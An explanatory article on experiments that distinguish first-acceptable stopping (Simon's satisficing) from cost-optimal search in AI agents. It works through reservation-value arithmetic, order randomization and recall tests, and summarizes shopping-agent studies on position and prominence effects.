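# Experiments that tell first-acceptable stopping from cost-optimal search in AI agents

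## Two stopping rules and why they can look the same

Search theory studies how people and machines search through options when they can learn an option's quality only by inspecting it. For example, a buyer might visit one shop after another, a worker might wait for job offers, or a software agent might request quotes from suppliers. Each inspection takes time, effort or money, so the searcher usually stops and takes an option before seeing them all.

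There are two standard explanations for why a searcher stops early. Under *first-acceptable stopping*, the searcher takes the first option that meets a fixed standard, which is a form of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Under *cost-optimal search*, the searcher stops when the expected gain from one more look no longer exceeds its cost. To predict how an AI agent will behave in an unfamiliar setting, we need to know which rule it follows. If the cost of a look falls, for instance, a cost-optimal agent will search longer but a first-acceptable agent won't. In a single unchanging setting, though, the two can stop at the same option every time.

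### A search task for an AI agent

Suppose an experimenter asks an AI agent (here, a language model that can call software tools) to choose a supplier from a long list. One tool reveals the next supplier and its value in points, and charges a fee in points. A second tool accepts a supplier and ends the task. The agent's payoff is the value of the supplier it accepts minus the total fees. The fee is the *search cost*, which could also be money, a discount on the final reward, or one call from a limited allowance. In the basic version, the agent also has *recall*, meaning it may accept a supplier it passed over earlier.

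In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the same structure in terms of boxes. At each step, the agent either opens a closed box, paying its cost and learning the exact reward inside, or selects an open box and ends the task. The agent keeps only the reward from the selected box, however many it has opened. Economists call this Pandora's box problem.

The software logs each option the agent inspected, in order, with its value and the point at which the agent stopped. The tool should reveal one option per call, because if a call returns a page of ten suppliers, the log doesn't show which of them the model weighed or in what order.

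Randomly drawn options can reveal little about where an agent draws the line, since almost any agent would accept a 95 that appears first or pass over a string of 30s. Experimenters can instead use *planted options*, whose value and position they set themselves so that agents in different conditions face the same choice. For example, one set of runs might show two poor suppliers and then a 78. If the agent passes over the 78 but accepts an 82 in the same position in another set, its *threshold* (the value at which it stops in practice, whatever rule it follows) falls between the two. The planted values have to be plausible draws from the pool that the instructions describe, or the agent has reason to doubt the instructions.

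Some search tasks cannot separate the two rules, even in principle. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives language models a version of Pandora's box in which exactly one box holds a prize of value 1. At each step, the agent can commit to a box and finish, or verify a box, which multiplies the agent's final reward by a discount factor γ. The best policy is to commit once the probability that a box holds the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to verify the remaining box most likely to hold it. This is a good test of whether a model weighs uncertainty against the discount. But a verified box is worth either 1 or 0, so an agent that has found the prize stops under both rules. To distinguish a fixed standard from a calculated one, a task needs options with values between 0 and 1.

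### Simon's rule

First-acceptable stopping goes back to Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon thought that economic theory credited people with far more knowledge and computing power than they have, and he looked for procedures a limited mind could carry out. One of his examples is a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and sorts offers only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, he has to answer each before the next comes in, and he takes the first satisfactory one. One of Simon's answers to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 is that the seller may never have both offers at once.

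The standard that divides satisfactory from unsatisfactory is the *aspiration level*. It matters for the experiments that the seller does not calculate this level from the cost of waiting another day or the spread of offers he might receive. Simon considered it a strength that the searcher need not estimate the cost of further information, because he thought people generally do not know it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that satisficing is merely a less demanding approximation to optimising. In its account, the searcher aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently depending on whether he has reached it.

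One weakness of a fixed standard is that every option may fall short of it. In the simulations of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is too high. In the supplier task, an agent that requires 105 points will inspect the whole list if no supplier scores above 100.

Simon saw this and allowed the aspiration level to change. It rises when a searcher easily finds satisfactory options and falls when the searcher has difficulty, until a satisfactory option exists. He called this a vague principle and did not formalize it. He had in mind changes from one choice to the next, but a searcher can also lower its level during a single search. A level that changes in this way is an *adaptive aspiration*, and it will complicate the experiments more than a fixed level.

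### Cost-optimal search

The other rule is based on the cost of searching. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, argued that a buyer comparing prices should search until the cost of search equals its expected marginal return. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, applied optimal stopping theory to a worker who decides after each job offer whether to accept it or wait for another.

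The reasoning runs as follows. Let y be the best value so far, c the cost of a look, and X the unknown value of the next option. Stopping now brings y. Looking once more and then stopping brings whichever of y and X is larger, minus c. So the look improves the result by X − y when X turns out higher, by nothing when it does not, and costs c either way. The higher y already is, the smaller the improvement the agent can expect. At one particular value of y, the expected improvement exactly pays for the look. That value is the *reservation value* R, and it solves

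c = E[max(X − R, 0)]

where E stands for the average over everything the next option might turn out to be. Take a box that costs 1 to open and holds either 14 or nothing, with equal chances. Scully and Terenin give its reservation value as 12: half the time the agent gains 2 over what it had, which is 1 on average, the price of opening the box.

The equation covers only the next look, but an agent with many looks left does not need to plan further. Dean (2017), in a set of lecture notes titled *Search and Satisficing*, shows this by working backwards from the last option. If the best value so far is below R, one more look is already worth its cost, and the chance of further looks can only add to its value. If the best value is above R, another look is not worth its cost now or later, because with recall the best value so far never goes down. The agent therefore keeps the same R throughout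 the search.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the general solution. When options look alike in advance, the agent searches until it finds a reward above their common reservation value, R. When they differ in advance, there is also a rule about which to open first. Weitzman acknowledges that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The searcher knows the distribution of values and the search cost, cares only about the expected payoff, has full recall, looks at one option at a time and faces no binding deadline. If any of these assumptions fails, even a perfectly rational agent may stop somewhere other than R, so an experiment has to satisfy them all and state them in its instructions.

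Engineers have built cost-optimal stopping into AI systems. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated queries to one language model as identical boxes, each with a cost to open. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies the same theory to choosing among several models when estimating the value of each is costly. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew responses from a language model one by one, scored each with a second model, and stopped when the expected improvement no longer covered the cost of another sample. We can find the stopping rule in systems like these by reading the program, but we can't do that when a language model decides for itself when to accept a supplier.

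### The base example

Let supplier values be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and let each look cost 2 points. The instructions tell the agent both facts, and the list is long enough not to run out. (With fifty suppliers, the chance that none reaches 80 is about one in 70,000.)

For a current best value of y, the next supplier beats it with probability (100 − y)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − y)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of (100 − y)²/200. An agent holding a 70 can expect to gain 4.5 points from another look, more than the 2 it pays, so it goes on. An agent holding an 85 can expect about 1.1 points, so it stops. Setting the expected gain equal to c gives

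R = 100 − √(200c)

and a cost of 2 makes R equal to 80.

One supplier in five is worth 80 or more. McCall shows that the average number of looks is one divided by the probability that an offer is acceptable, so the agent looks at five suppliers on average. The suppliers it accepts are worth 90 on average, and subtracting 10 points for five looks leaves an average payoff of 80. This equals R because the critical value in McCall's model is the expected return from searching optimally.

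A second agent could ignore the cost and the distribution and simply have an aspiration level of 80. On every list the experimenter could draw from the pool, it would accept the same supplier after the same number of calls and end with the same score. Running the experiment a thousand times would therefore give a more precise estimate of the 80, but wouldn't show whether the agent had derived it from the cost and the distribution. After deriving the optimal rule, Dean remarks to his students that it "sounds exactly like satisficing".

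A threshold other than 80 doesn't make the test easier, because nearly any threshold is optimal for some cost. An agent's *implied cost* is the cost at which its observed threshold would be optimal. In this example, it is (100 − threshold)²/200.

| Threshold | Average looks | Average payoff when a look costs 2 | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.3 | 78.3 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 4 | 79.5 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 5 | 80 | 2 |
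| 85 | 6.7 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 75 | 0.5 |

An agent that stops at 70 may have an aspiration level of 70. Or it may be carefully weighing the expected gain from each tool call against a loss of 4.5 points, which is the stated fee plus an extra amount the agent adds itself. The table also shows that scores are a poor guide to which rule an agent uses. An agent can set its threshold anywhere from 75 to 85 and lose less than one point on average, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that the agent calculated anything.

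Papers also use "satisficing" for both rules. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, use it for stopping at any fixed reservation level, including one that the environment determines, so a cost-optimal searcher in the base example counts as a satisficer. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), under the heading of Simon's satisficing, describes an agent that stops once the marginal gain from further planning no longer exceeds the marginal cost, which is Stigler's rule. A finding that an agent "satisfices" may therefore mean only that it has a threshold, without showing where the threshold comes from.

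### Why final choices reveal even less

So far we have assumed that the experimenter has the full log. Many datasets contain only the menu and the final choice, which makes it hard to test for satisficing at all.

Dean considers two cases. In the first, the searcher always goes through the options in the same order. Satisficing then makes the same prediction as ordinary maximising, because the searcher behaves as though it ranked acceptable options by their position in that order, and an observer who does not know its tastes cannot tell that ranking from a preference. In the second case, the order may change from one choice to the next. Satisficing then fits any data, because the observer can assume that every option was acceptable and that the searcher saw the chosen one first.

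Knowing the true values does not help much in telling the two rules apart. Suppose an agent picks a supplier worth 60 from a menu of 60, 75 and 90, and the next day picks the 90 from the same menu. An aspiration level of 50 explains both choices if the agent saw the 60 first on one day and the 90 first on the other. The cost-optimal account can explain them in a similar way, because an agent with a search cost of 8 points or more per look would also stop at a 60. Caplin and colleagues note that the satisficing model has testable implications for choice data only on the assumption that the search order never changes. In their own experiment, they paid people to reveal their provisional choices as they searched.

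Simon touched on this difficulty. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another, but nobody can predict which mate he will find, because there is no theory of the order in which he examines moves. Simon observed that when someone sells a house, the environment sets the order of the offers, so "first satisfactory" has a precise meaning. An agent that inspects one supplier per tool call is in the same position as the house seller.

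### Other rules that stop early

A log that records the order in which an agent saw its options can at least show that the agent follows neither rule. An agent that passes over an option scoring 83 and later accepts one scoring 79 has no fixed threshold, calculated or not. It may be following one of four other rules, and a test that ignores them could easily attribute their effects to the wrong explanation.

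Adaptive aspiration is the most awkward of the four for an experimenter, because the searcher responds to its surroundings. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turns Simon's remarks into an algorithm that inspects options one at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one. It adjusts both the aspiration level and the maximum number of options it will explore according to how hard the search has been. In Wall's simulated organisations, the aspiration levels oscillated and some went negative. An adaptive searcher's level falls in a poor pool and rises in a rich one, much as a reservation value would. The two rules look most alike when the agent has to learn what the pool contains, because a cost-optimal searcher then also revises its expectations after a run of bad draws. BEACON, for example, forms a first estimate from three samples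 and updates it with every further one. Stating the distribution in the instructions removes that reason for a cost-optimal agent to move its threshold.

*Fixed-sample search* means inspecting a number of options set in advance and taking the best of them. The idea comes from Stigler, who applied it to a buyer collecting price quotes. In his example, half the sellers ask 2 dollars and half ask 3, so a second quote saves 25 cents on average and a third saves another 12.5. If each quote costs 10 cents, the buyer should plan on three, because a fourth would save only about 6 cents. This plan wastes money when the first seller asks 2 dollars, since no other seller asks less. In the base example, the best fixed sample is six suppliers, with an average payoff of 73.7, against 80 for the threshold rule.

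Language-model engineers call this method Best-of-N. It generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This can waste many samples. On mathematical reasoning problems with the model Qwen2.5-7B, Wan and colleagues report 55.2% accuracy with 32 samples per question and 54.0% with BEACON, which used an average of 6.5 samples.

An agent may also make a *full comparison*, inspecting every option and taking the best. This is easy to spot in the log when the list is long, but harder when it is short. Errors make it harder still, because a searcher who examines every option but misjudges some of them will also end up with less than the best. Caplin and colleagues had to test that explanation separately before rejecting it for their human subjects.

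Finally, the agent may *stop by the clock*. AI agents often have a limit on turns or on the amount of text they can process, and an agent close to its limit may accept the best option so far, regardless of its value. This resembles fixed-sample search when every look uses the same share of the limit. If some looks use more than others, the number of looks before stopping will vary, whereas in fixed-sample search it stays the same.

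The next table applies all six rules to two lists of five suppliers, with recall and a cost of 2. The adaptive agent starts with a level of 90 and lowers it by 2 after each supplier that falls short of it. The fixed sample is five, and the time limit allows five calls.

| Rule | Stops when | List 62, 41, 77, 58, 84 | List 91, 41, 77, 58, 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-acceptable stopping | An option reaches the aspiration level of 80 | Fifth look, takes 84 | First look, takes 91 |
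| Cost-optimal search | The best value so far reaches R = 80 | Fifth look, takes 84 | First look, takes 91 |
| Adaptive aspiration | An option reaches the current level | Fifth look, takes 84 | First look, takes 91 |
| Fixed-sample search | The agent has seen five options | Fifth look, takes 84 | Fifth look, takes 91 |
| Full comparison | No options remain | Fifth look, takes 84 | Fifth look, takes 91 |
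| Stopping by the clock | The allowance runs out | Fifth look, takes 84 | Fifth look, takes 91 |

All six rules produce the same log on the first list. Putting a 91 at the front separates out the three rules that ignore value until the end. Ordinary draws would separate them too, given enough runs on a longer list. A rule with a threshold of 80 stops at the first look in one run in five and goes past the fifth in about one in three, while a fixed sample of five always stops at the fifth. First-acceptable stopping, adaptive aspiration and cost-optimal search produce matching logs on both lists.

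## Randomizing the order of options

The easiest way to start separating these rules is to reorder the list of suppliers while keeping their values and the fee the same. An agent that compares every supplier will choose the same one each time, but an agent that stops early will often choose a different one because it never reaches the suppliers near the end.

### The position curve

Take the base example, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and plant a supplier worth 95 at position k. The other suppliers are random draws. An agent with a threshold of 80 accepts the 95 if it gets that far, and it gets that far only if every earlier supplier fell short of 80. Let p be the chance that a random supplier is acceptable. Each of the k − 1 earlier suppliers falls short with probability 1 − p, so the agent chooses the planted supplier with probability

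(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If the threshold is 80, p is 0.2. The agent therefore chooses the 95 every time when it comes first, 80% of the time when it comes second, 41% when it comes fifth and 13% when it comes tenth.

The threshold affects this formula through p in the same way, whichever rule set it. A falling curve is therefore good evidence that an agent goes through the options in turn and stops at a good one, but it doesn't show which of the two rules set the threshold.

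Randomizing the order can help with some of the other rules. The next table gives the chance that an agent chooses the 95 when it is in each of the first six positions in a list of ten. The adaptive agent again starts at 90 and drops by 2 after each miss.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-acceptable stopping, aspiration level 80 | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
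| Cost-optimal search, R = 80 | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| Adaptive aspiration, starting at 90 | 100% | 90% | 79% | 68% | 57% | 47% |
| Fixed sample of five | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| Full comparison | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Under full comparison the curve is flat, because the 95 wins whenever none of the other nine suppliers beats it, regardless of its position. With a fixed sample, the curve is flat and then drops sharply. The adaptive agent's curve gets steeper as its acceptance level falls, whereas a fixed threshold's curve falls by the same fraction at every step. The adaptive agent is harder to identify, because a fixed threshold of 87 would give a curve within 4 points of the adaptive one at all six positions, and with 100 runs per position the standard error on each share can be as large as 5 points.

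In an easier version of the test, the experimenter sets every value. The agent sees the list 40, 85, 62, 95, 30 in half the runs and 40, 95, 62, 85, 30 in the other half. An agent that stops at the first value above a threshold of 80 will take the 85 from the first list and the 95 from the second, while one that compares all the options will take the 95 from both. The log can also show whether the agent stopped early, because an agent that stopped at the 85 will not have looked at anything after it. If it looked at all five suppliers and still chose the 85, early stopping does not explain the choice.

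*A Satisficing Choice Model* provides evidence that people stop early in this way. Marketing researchers recorded what people looked at and what they chose, then fitted a model in which people stop at a satisfactory product, so their choice depends on the order in which they evaluate the products. This model predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit, which scores all the products and ignores the order. The result favours stopping over full comparison, but people who stop at a calculated reservation value would also choose differently if the order changed.

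### Making inspection free

Repeating the order experiment with a fee of zero can distinguish the two rules. The reservation value then rises to 100, the top of the range, because checking another supplier is free and might turn up a better one. A cost-optimal agent with recall checks all ten suppliers and takes the best, so its curve becomes flat at 63%. An agent with an aspiration level of 80 keeps its old curve of 100%, 80%, 64%.

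Here, an agent that accepts an 85 with nine free looks remaining loses about 7 points on average, and one that accepts an 80 loses about 11. In the base example, stopping at 85 was almost optimal.

The weakness of this test is that the agent may not treat a look as free. Each look still takes a tool call, adds text to the agent's context and uses up turns. An agent that privately counts each call as a loss of 1.1 points would be right to stop at 85. The experimenter can make this less likely by stating that calls are free and unlimited, keeping the list short and making sure the agent won't reach a turn limit. These steps don't prove that the agent counts no loss for a call, which is one reason to vary a stated fee as well.

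### Letting the agent choose the order

So far the agent has had to take the suppliers in the order given. A different test lets it open them in any order. This would add little in the base example, because the suppliers look alike in advance. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) points out that any search order is optimal when all boxes have the same reservation value. A cost-optimal agent could therefore just follow the list.

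If the boxes instead have different costs and different odds, and the agent knows them, Weitzman's rule gives each box an index, called its reservation value. The agent opens the box with the highest index first and stops once the best value found so far is higher than the index of every unopened box. A box's index depends only on its inspection cost and the distribution of its contents, as *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) notes, so the box's place in the list doesn't affect its index.

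Suppose there are two boxes:

- Box A costs 15 to open and pays 100 or 55, with equal odds.
- Box B costs 20 to open and pays 240 one time in five, and otherwise nothing.

The cost-optimal agent opens box B first because B has the higher index, 140 against 70 for A. It does so even though A is cheaper to open, pays more on average (77.5 against 48) and never pays less than 55. An agent already holding 70 would gain 30 half the time by opening A, an average gain of 15, which is equal to A's fee. An agent holding 140 would gain 100 one time in five by opening B, an average gain of 20, which is equal to B's fee.

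Opening B first gives a higher average payoff because the agent can sometimes avoid A's fee. An agent that opens A first should always open B too. Even if it already has 100, B offers an extra 140 one time in five, which is worth 28 on average, for a fee of 20. The agent therefore pays both fees, 35 in total. It ends up with 240 one time in five and A's prize otherwise, an average of 110 before fees and 75 after. An agent that opens B first finds the 240 one time in five and can then skip A's fee of 15. This saves 3 points on average and raises the payoff to 78.

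Suppose an agent has an aspiration level of 50 and opens boxes in the order listed. If A is listed first, the agent opens it, finds at least 55 and stops. Its average payoff is 77.5 minus 15, or 62.5.

| Agent | List headed by A | List headed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-optimal | Opens B first, earns 78 | Opens B first, earns 78 |
| Aspiration level 50, follows the list | Opens A and stops, earns 62.5 | Opens B first, earns 78 |
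| Aspiration level 110, follows the list | Opens A and then B, earns 75 | Opens B first, earns 78 |

The right-hand column shows why the experimenter has to run both lists. All three agents open the same boxes and earn the same amount when B comes first, but only the cost-optimal agent skips A when A comes first.

The first box the agent opens is a much better measure than the payoff. Payoffs under the optimal policy have a standard deviation of about 74 points, so an experimenter would need thousands of runs to detect a difference of 3 points. The experimenter can read the choice of box from the log after a single action.

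An agent might also open B first because it is drawn to the largest prize. To check for this, the experimenter can cut the chance of winning 240 from one in five to one in ten. The index of B falls to 40, so a cost-optimal agent now starts with A, while an agent drawn to the largest prize still starts with B. An agent that always starts with A may be ranking boxes by their average, or may dislike risk. First-acceptable stopping doesn't require an agent to follow the list order, because the rule only covers when to stop. The test detects whether the agent used costs and odds to plan its search. A fixed standard alone can't easily explain a first choice that changes correctly with the index.

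The instructions have to state the costs and odds, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's beliefs can often find some that make its order look optimal. *Feasible Search Behavior* applies Weitzman's rule in reverse, from an observed order to the beliefs that would make it optimal. Those beliefs must imply indices that never rise from one box to the next.

Each look must also cost the same wherever the box appears. *Sequential Search with Planning* models a searcher that faces planning and adjustment costs, and whose thresholds depend on how much of the sequence it has already paid to cover. Similarly, reaching a product on page 40 of an online shop can take more clicks than reaching one on page 1. A cost-optimal agent would then have good reason to favour early options.

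### Position effects when everything is in view

Researchers have randomized the order of options in several shopping experiments with AI agents. An option's position often affects whether agents choose it, even when they have no search to stop early.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES. It shows an agent eight products in a single screenshot, in two rows of four. There are no product pages to open, so the agent has every fact it needs before it chooses. The researchers ran 500 scenarios in each of eight product categories, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated how much each feature changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

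All three models preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed. With the eight products set equal, the fitted model gives the following shares for the top row. Without any position effect, each share would be 12.5%.

| Model | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |

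GPT-4.1's results are consistent with reading from the top left and taking the first good product, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't favor the first product in reading order. There is also no inspection log to show which products a model considered before choosing, because it receives all eight at once. Allouah and colleagues found that position effects persisted when they replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list in text, and that telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce them. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, which looks more like a quirk of the model than a search strategy.

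A second experiment comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs, in random order. The researchers instruct it to visit every tab, note what it finds, and put the better product in the cart. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

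When ratings and prices were equal, 13 of the 17 models were significantly sensitive to order, and 12 of those 13 preferred the product they viewed second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, being viewed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by about 50 percentage points. Early stopping would produce the opposite pattern. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which favored the product viewed first by about 93 points.

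Cherep and colleagues recorded up to ten of the agents' actions per trial and report that agents generally inspected both products before choosing, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the results for most of the models. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the obvious check is whether it opened the second tab. If it did, its preference for the first product is a position bias; otherwise, it stopped early and disobeyed its instructions.

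Order mattered less when the products differed in rating and price. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, being viewed first had an effect of −47 points when ratings and prices were equal, but only −2 points with the original, unequal products. Many of these models seem to use order mainly to break ties. Experimenters should therefore avoid including options of nearly equal value, because a tie-breaking habit may look like a stopping rule.

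### One at a time and all at once

The remedy is to show the same options in the same orders under two conditions. In one, the tool reveals one supplier per call and the agent may stop at any point. In the other, a single call returns the whole list. An agent that already has the whole list can't save calls by stopping early, so a cost-optimal agent takes the best supplier wherever it appears. A position bias should appear in both conditions.

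Suppose an agent that receives the full list picks the 95 in about 63% of runs, whatever its position. When the suppliers arrive one by one, the agent picks the 95 in all runs if it comes first and in 41% if it comes fifth. A general bias toward early positions can't explain this difference, because the agent showed no such bias with the full list. If the rate instead falls by the same amount in both conditions, the experiment gives no evidence of early stopping.

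A language model could still read a returned list from the top and choose the first supplier that is good enough, all within a single response, and the log wouldn't show it. The control is therefore most informative when the all-at-once curve is flat.

The ABxLab results suggest adding another condition, in which the agent sees the suppliers one at a time but can choose only after seeing the last, so it cannot stop early. If the agent prefers recent options here, the same preference probably counteracts early stopping in the main experiment and makes the curve look flatter than it should.

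Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) came close to running this comparison in *Magentic Marketplace*. They simulated a market in which assistant agents buy on behalf of customers and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The researchers tested separately for bias towards businesses listed first and towards proposals that arrived first.

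In the list test, the assistant saw three identical businesses in varying order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived made a far larger difference. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest effect when hiring contractors, taking the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown almost no preference for the first business in a list, a general bias towards early positions does not explain this well. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents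 were satisficing by taking the first acceptable offer.

The published figures are shares of accepted proposals, so they don't show how many proposals an assistant had read when it paid. Assistants fetch their messages with a separate action, so a log of those actions could show this. An assistant that paid before a second proposal arrived stopped early, whereas one that had read all three and still took the first has some other bias.

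Even a complete log would not show where an assistant's threshold came from. The researchers told each assistant the average total price of the items its customer wanted. An assistant could treat that average as a fixed standard and accept any offer below it, or use it to judge that a better offer was too unlikely to be worth waiting for. The two tests also differ because a search result contains only a name and a description, while a proposal contains items and prices. A proper control would deliver the same proposals together in one condition and one after another in the other.

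### Early stopping in a full-sized shop

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *CAVEAT*. They built nine simulated marketplaces in which an agent can search, filter, sort, open product pages and buy. Each task has exactly one best product, which meets all the customer's requirements and fits their stated preferences better than any other qualifying product. The researchers can switch on sales tactics such as sponsored placement without changing the products.

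In one test, researchers moved a product other than the best one from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. They ran 20 tasks three times each, with and without the move.

| Position of the product | Runs in which the agent visited it | Runs in which the agent bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sponsored slot near the top | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

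First-acceptable stopping with a fixed standard does not fully explain this result. With the product in its normal position, agents visited it in 45 runs and never bought it. Under a fixed standard, a product good enough to buy near the top of the page should also have been good enough further down. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changed both whether agents saw the product and how they treated it after seeing it.

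Moving the product also added a sponsored label, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position. The label itself probably didn't attract the agents, because in ACES, where position and label varied independently, a sponsored tag made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. But those models were older and the page was simpler. A cleaner test would move the product without labelling it.

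A harder version of the benchmark has 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, and the best product is never on the first page of the default order. With the sales tactics off, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs. With all of them on, it stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

This is close to the free-inspection test. The shop charged nothing for looking at products, and no run reached the 250-step limit, so neither a stated cost nor the step limit explains why the agent stopped. A simple rule of buying the first product that meets the requirements doesn't explain the results either. An agent following that rule would rarely have found the single best product among 2,112, but this agent found it nine times in ten when the tactics were off.

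In a further experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and varied which one the request mentioned first. Every run ended within the first three pages. The agent bought the inspected product that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs under one wording and 41 of 50 under the other. This suggests that it was comparing products, but only within a small batch from the top of the results, which is closer to fixed-sample search than to first-acceptable stopping.

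The CAVEAT logs record the products an agent visited and the results page where it stopped, which is more than the other shopping experiments report. But each results page in the large shop shows 24 products at once, so the logs don't record the order in which the agent considered them. To draw a position curve in a shop like this, an experimenter would have to show one product per page, place the same unlabelled product at several depths, and record whether the agent kept looking after finding it.

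## Allowing or forbidding a return to earlier options

In the supplier task so far, the agent could accept a supplier it had passed over earlier. An experimenter can prevent this by making each supplier available only until the agent looks at the next one. On a long list, this should make no difference under either rule. On a short list, a cost-optimal agent that cannot go back should become less choosy as the suppliers run out, while an agent with a fixed aspiration level should not.

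### A long list

In the base example, the reservation value stays at 80 throughout the search, so a supplier that wasn't worth taking earlier never becomes worth taking. A cost-optimal agent therefore doesn't need recall. Neither does an agent with a fixed aspiration level, because an unsatisfactory supplier stays unsatisfactory.

People don't behave this way, at least at first. John Hey compared search with and without recall in *Still Searching* (1987). *Recall Searching with and without Recall* (Di Cagno, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2014) reports that most of Hey's subjects acted as if they had a threshold when they knew the distribution and couldn't go back, but that recall made this less likely. Hey supported the comparison with graphs and reported no significant test results.

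Di Cagno and colleagues repeated the experiment with 56 people in four groups of 14. The groups differed in whether people could return to earlier offers and whether the fee for an offer was fixed within a round or random. Each person searched five times, drawing offers from a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. They could request as many offers as they liked within three minutes, and earned the accepted offer minus the fees.

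| Group | Average offers requested | Searches that fit a threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, recall | 5.6 | 81% |
| Fixed fee, no recall | 4.2 | 91% |
| Random fee, recall | 5.6 | 78% |
| Random fee, no recall | 3.5 | 90% |

Across all groups, 85% of searches fit some threshold rule, meaning they ended at the highest offer the person had received. But anyone who took the first offer fits automatically, and more than a quarter of the 280 searches ended that way. The optimal rule fit 55% of searches, meaning they ended at the first offer above the reservation value, but a person with a fixed aspiration level would often stop there too.

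The effect of recall is more informative because neither rule predicts it. Di Cagno and colleagues consider several explanations, including risk aversion and a wish to avoid disappointment, but none explains why the gap in search length shrank with experience and was no longer significant by the fifth round. They suggest that beginners without recall are too afraid of losing a good offer, while beginners with recall are too optimistic about finding a better one. An AI agent might have similar tendencies, so a test on a short list needs a long list as a control, to measure how much recall changes the agent's behaviour when it should have no effect.

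### A list that runs out

Now suppose the list has only five suppliers. The agent has no recall and must accept the last supplier if it gets that far. We can find the optimal thresholds by working backwards.

Let V₁ be the payoff the agent can expect if it turns down the current supplier with one supplier left. It pays 2 and takes whatever comes, which is worth 50 on average, so V₁ = 48. With n suppliers left, it pays 2, sees the next value X, and then either keeps X or moves on, whichever is better:

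Vₙ = E[max(X, Vₙ₋₁)] − 2

For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average of the larger of X and some number v is 50 + v²/200. The recursion becomes

Vₙ = 48 + Vₙ₋₁²/200

The agent should accept the current supplier if it is worth more than Vₙ. With two suppliers left, for example, this threshold is 48 + 48²/200, or about 59.5.

| Suppliers not yet seen | Optimal threshold without recall | Optimal threshold with recall |
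|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.8 | 80 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 80 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 59.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 48 | 80 |

As the list gets longer, the threshold without recall approaches 80, the value the recursion leaves unchanged (48 + 80²/200 = 80).

With recall, the threshold stays at 80 even when only one supplier is left. Suppose the agent has just found a supplier worth 60. If it can return to that supplier, checking the last one improves its result by 8 points on average, for a search cost of 2, so it should continue. If it can't return, it should accept the 60, because continuing would replace it with a supplier worth 50 on average and add the same search cost.

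On a list of five, the cost-optimal agent makes 3.4 looks on average with recall and 2.6 without. An agent with an aspiration level of 80 makes 3.4 looks either way. Because it doesn't search less when recall is forbidden, it then earns 66.9 points on average, about 5 fewer than the 72.2 it could earn.

Di Cagno and colleagues know of only one other experiment that directly compared perfect recall with none, published by James Cox and Ronald Oaxaca in 1996. Its subjects knew that the number of offers was limited, and they requested more offers when they had recall. Cost-optimal search predicts an increase, but this one was smaller than would be optimal for someone who cares only about the average payoff. An increase alone is weak evidence for cost-optimal search, because Di Cagno and colleagues also found one when the list of offers was unlimited.

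### Changing how many options are left

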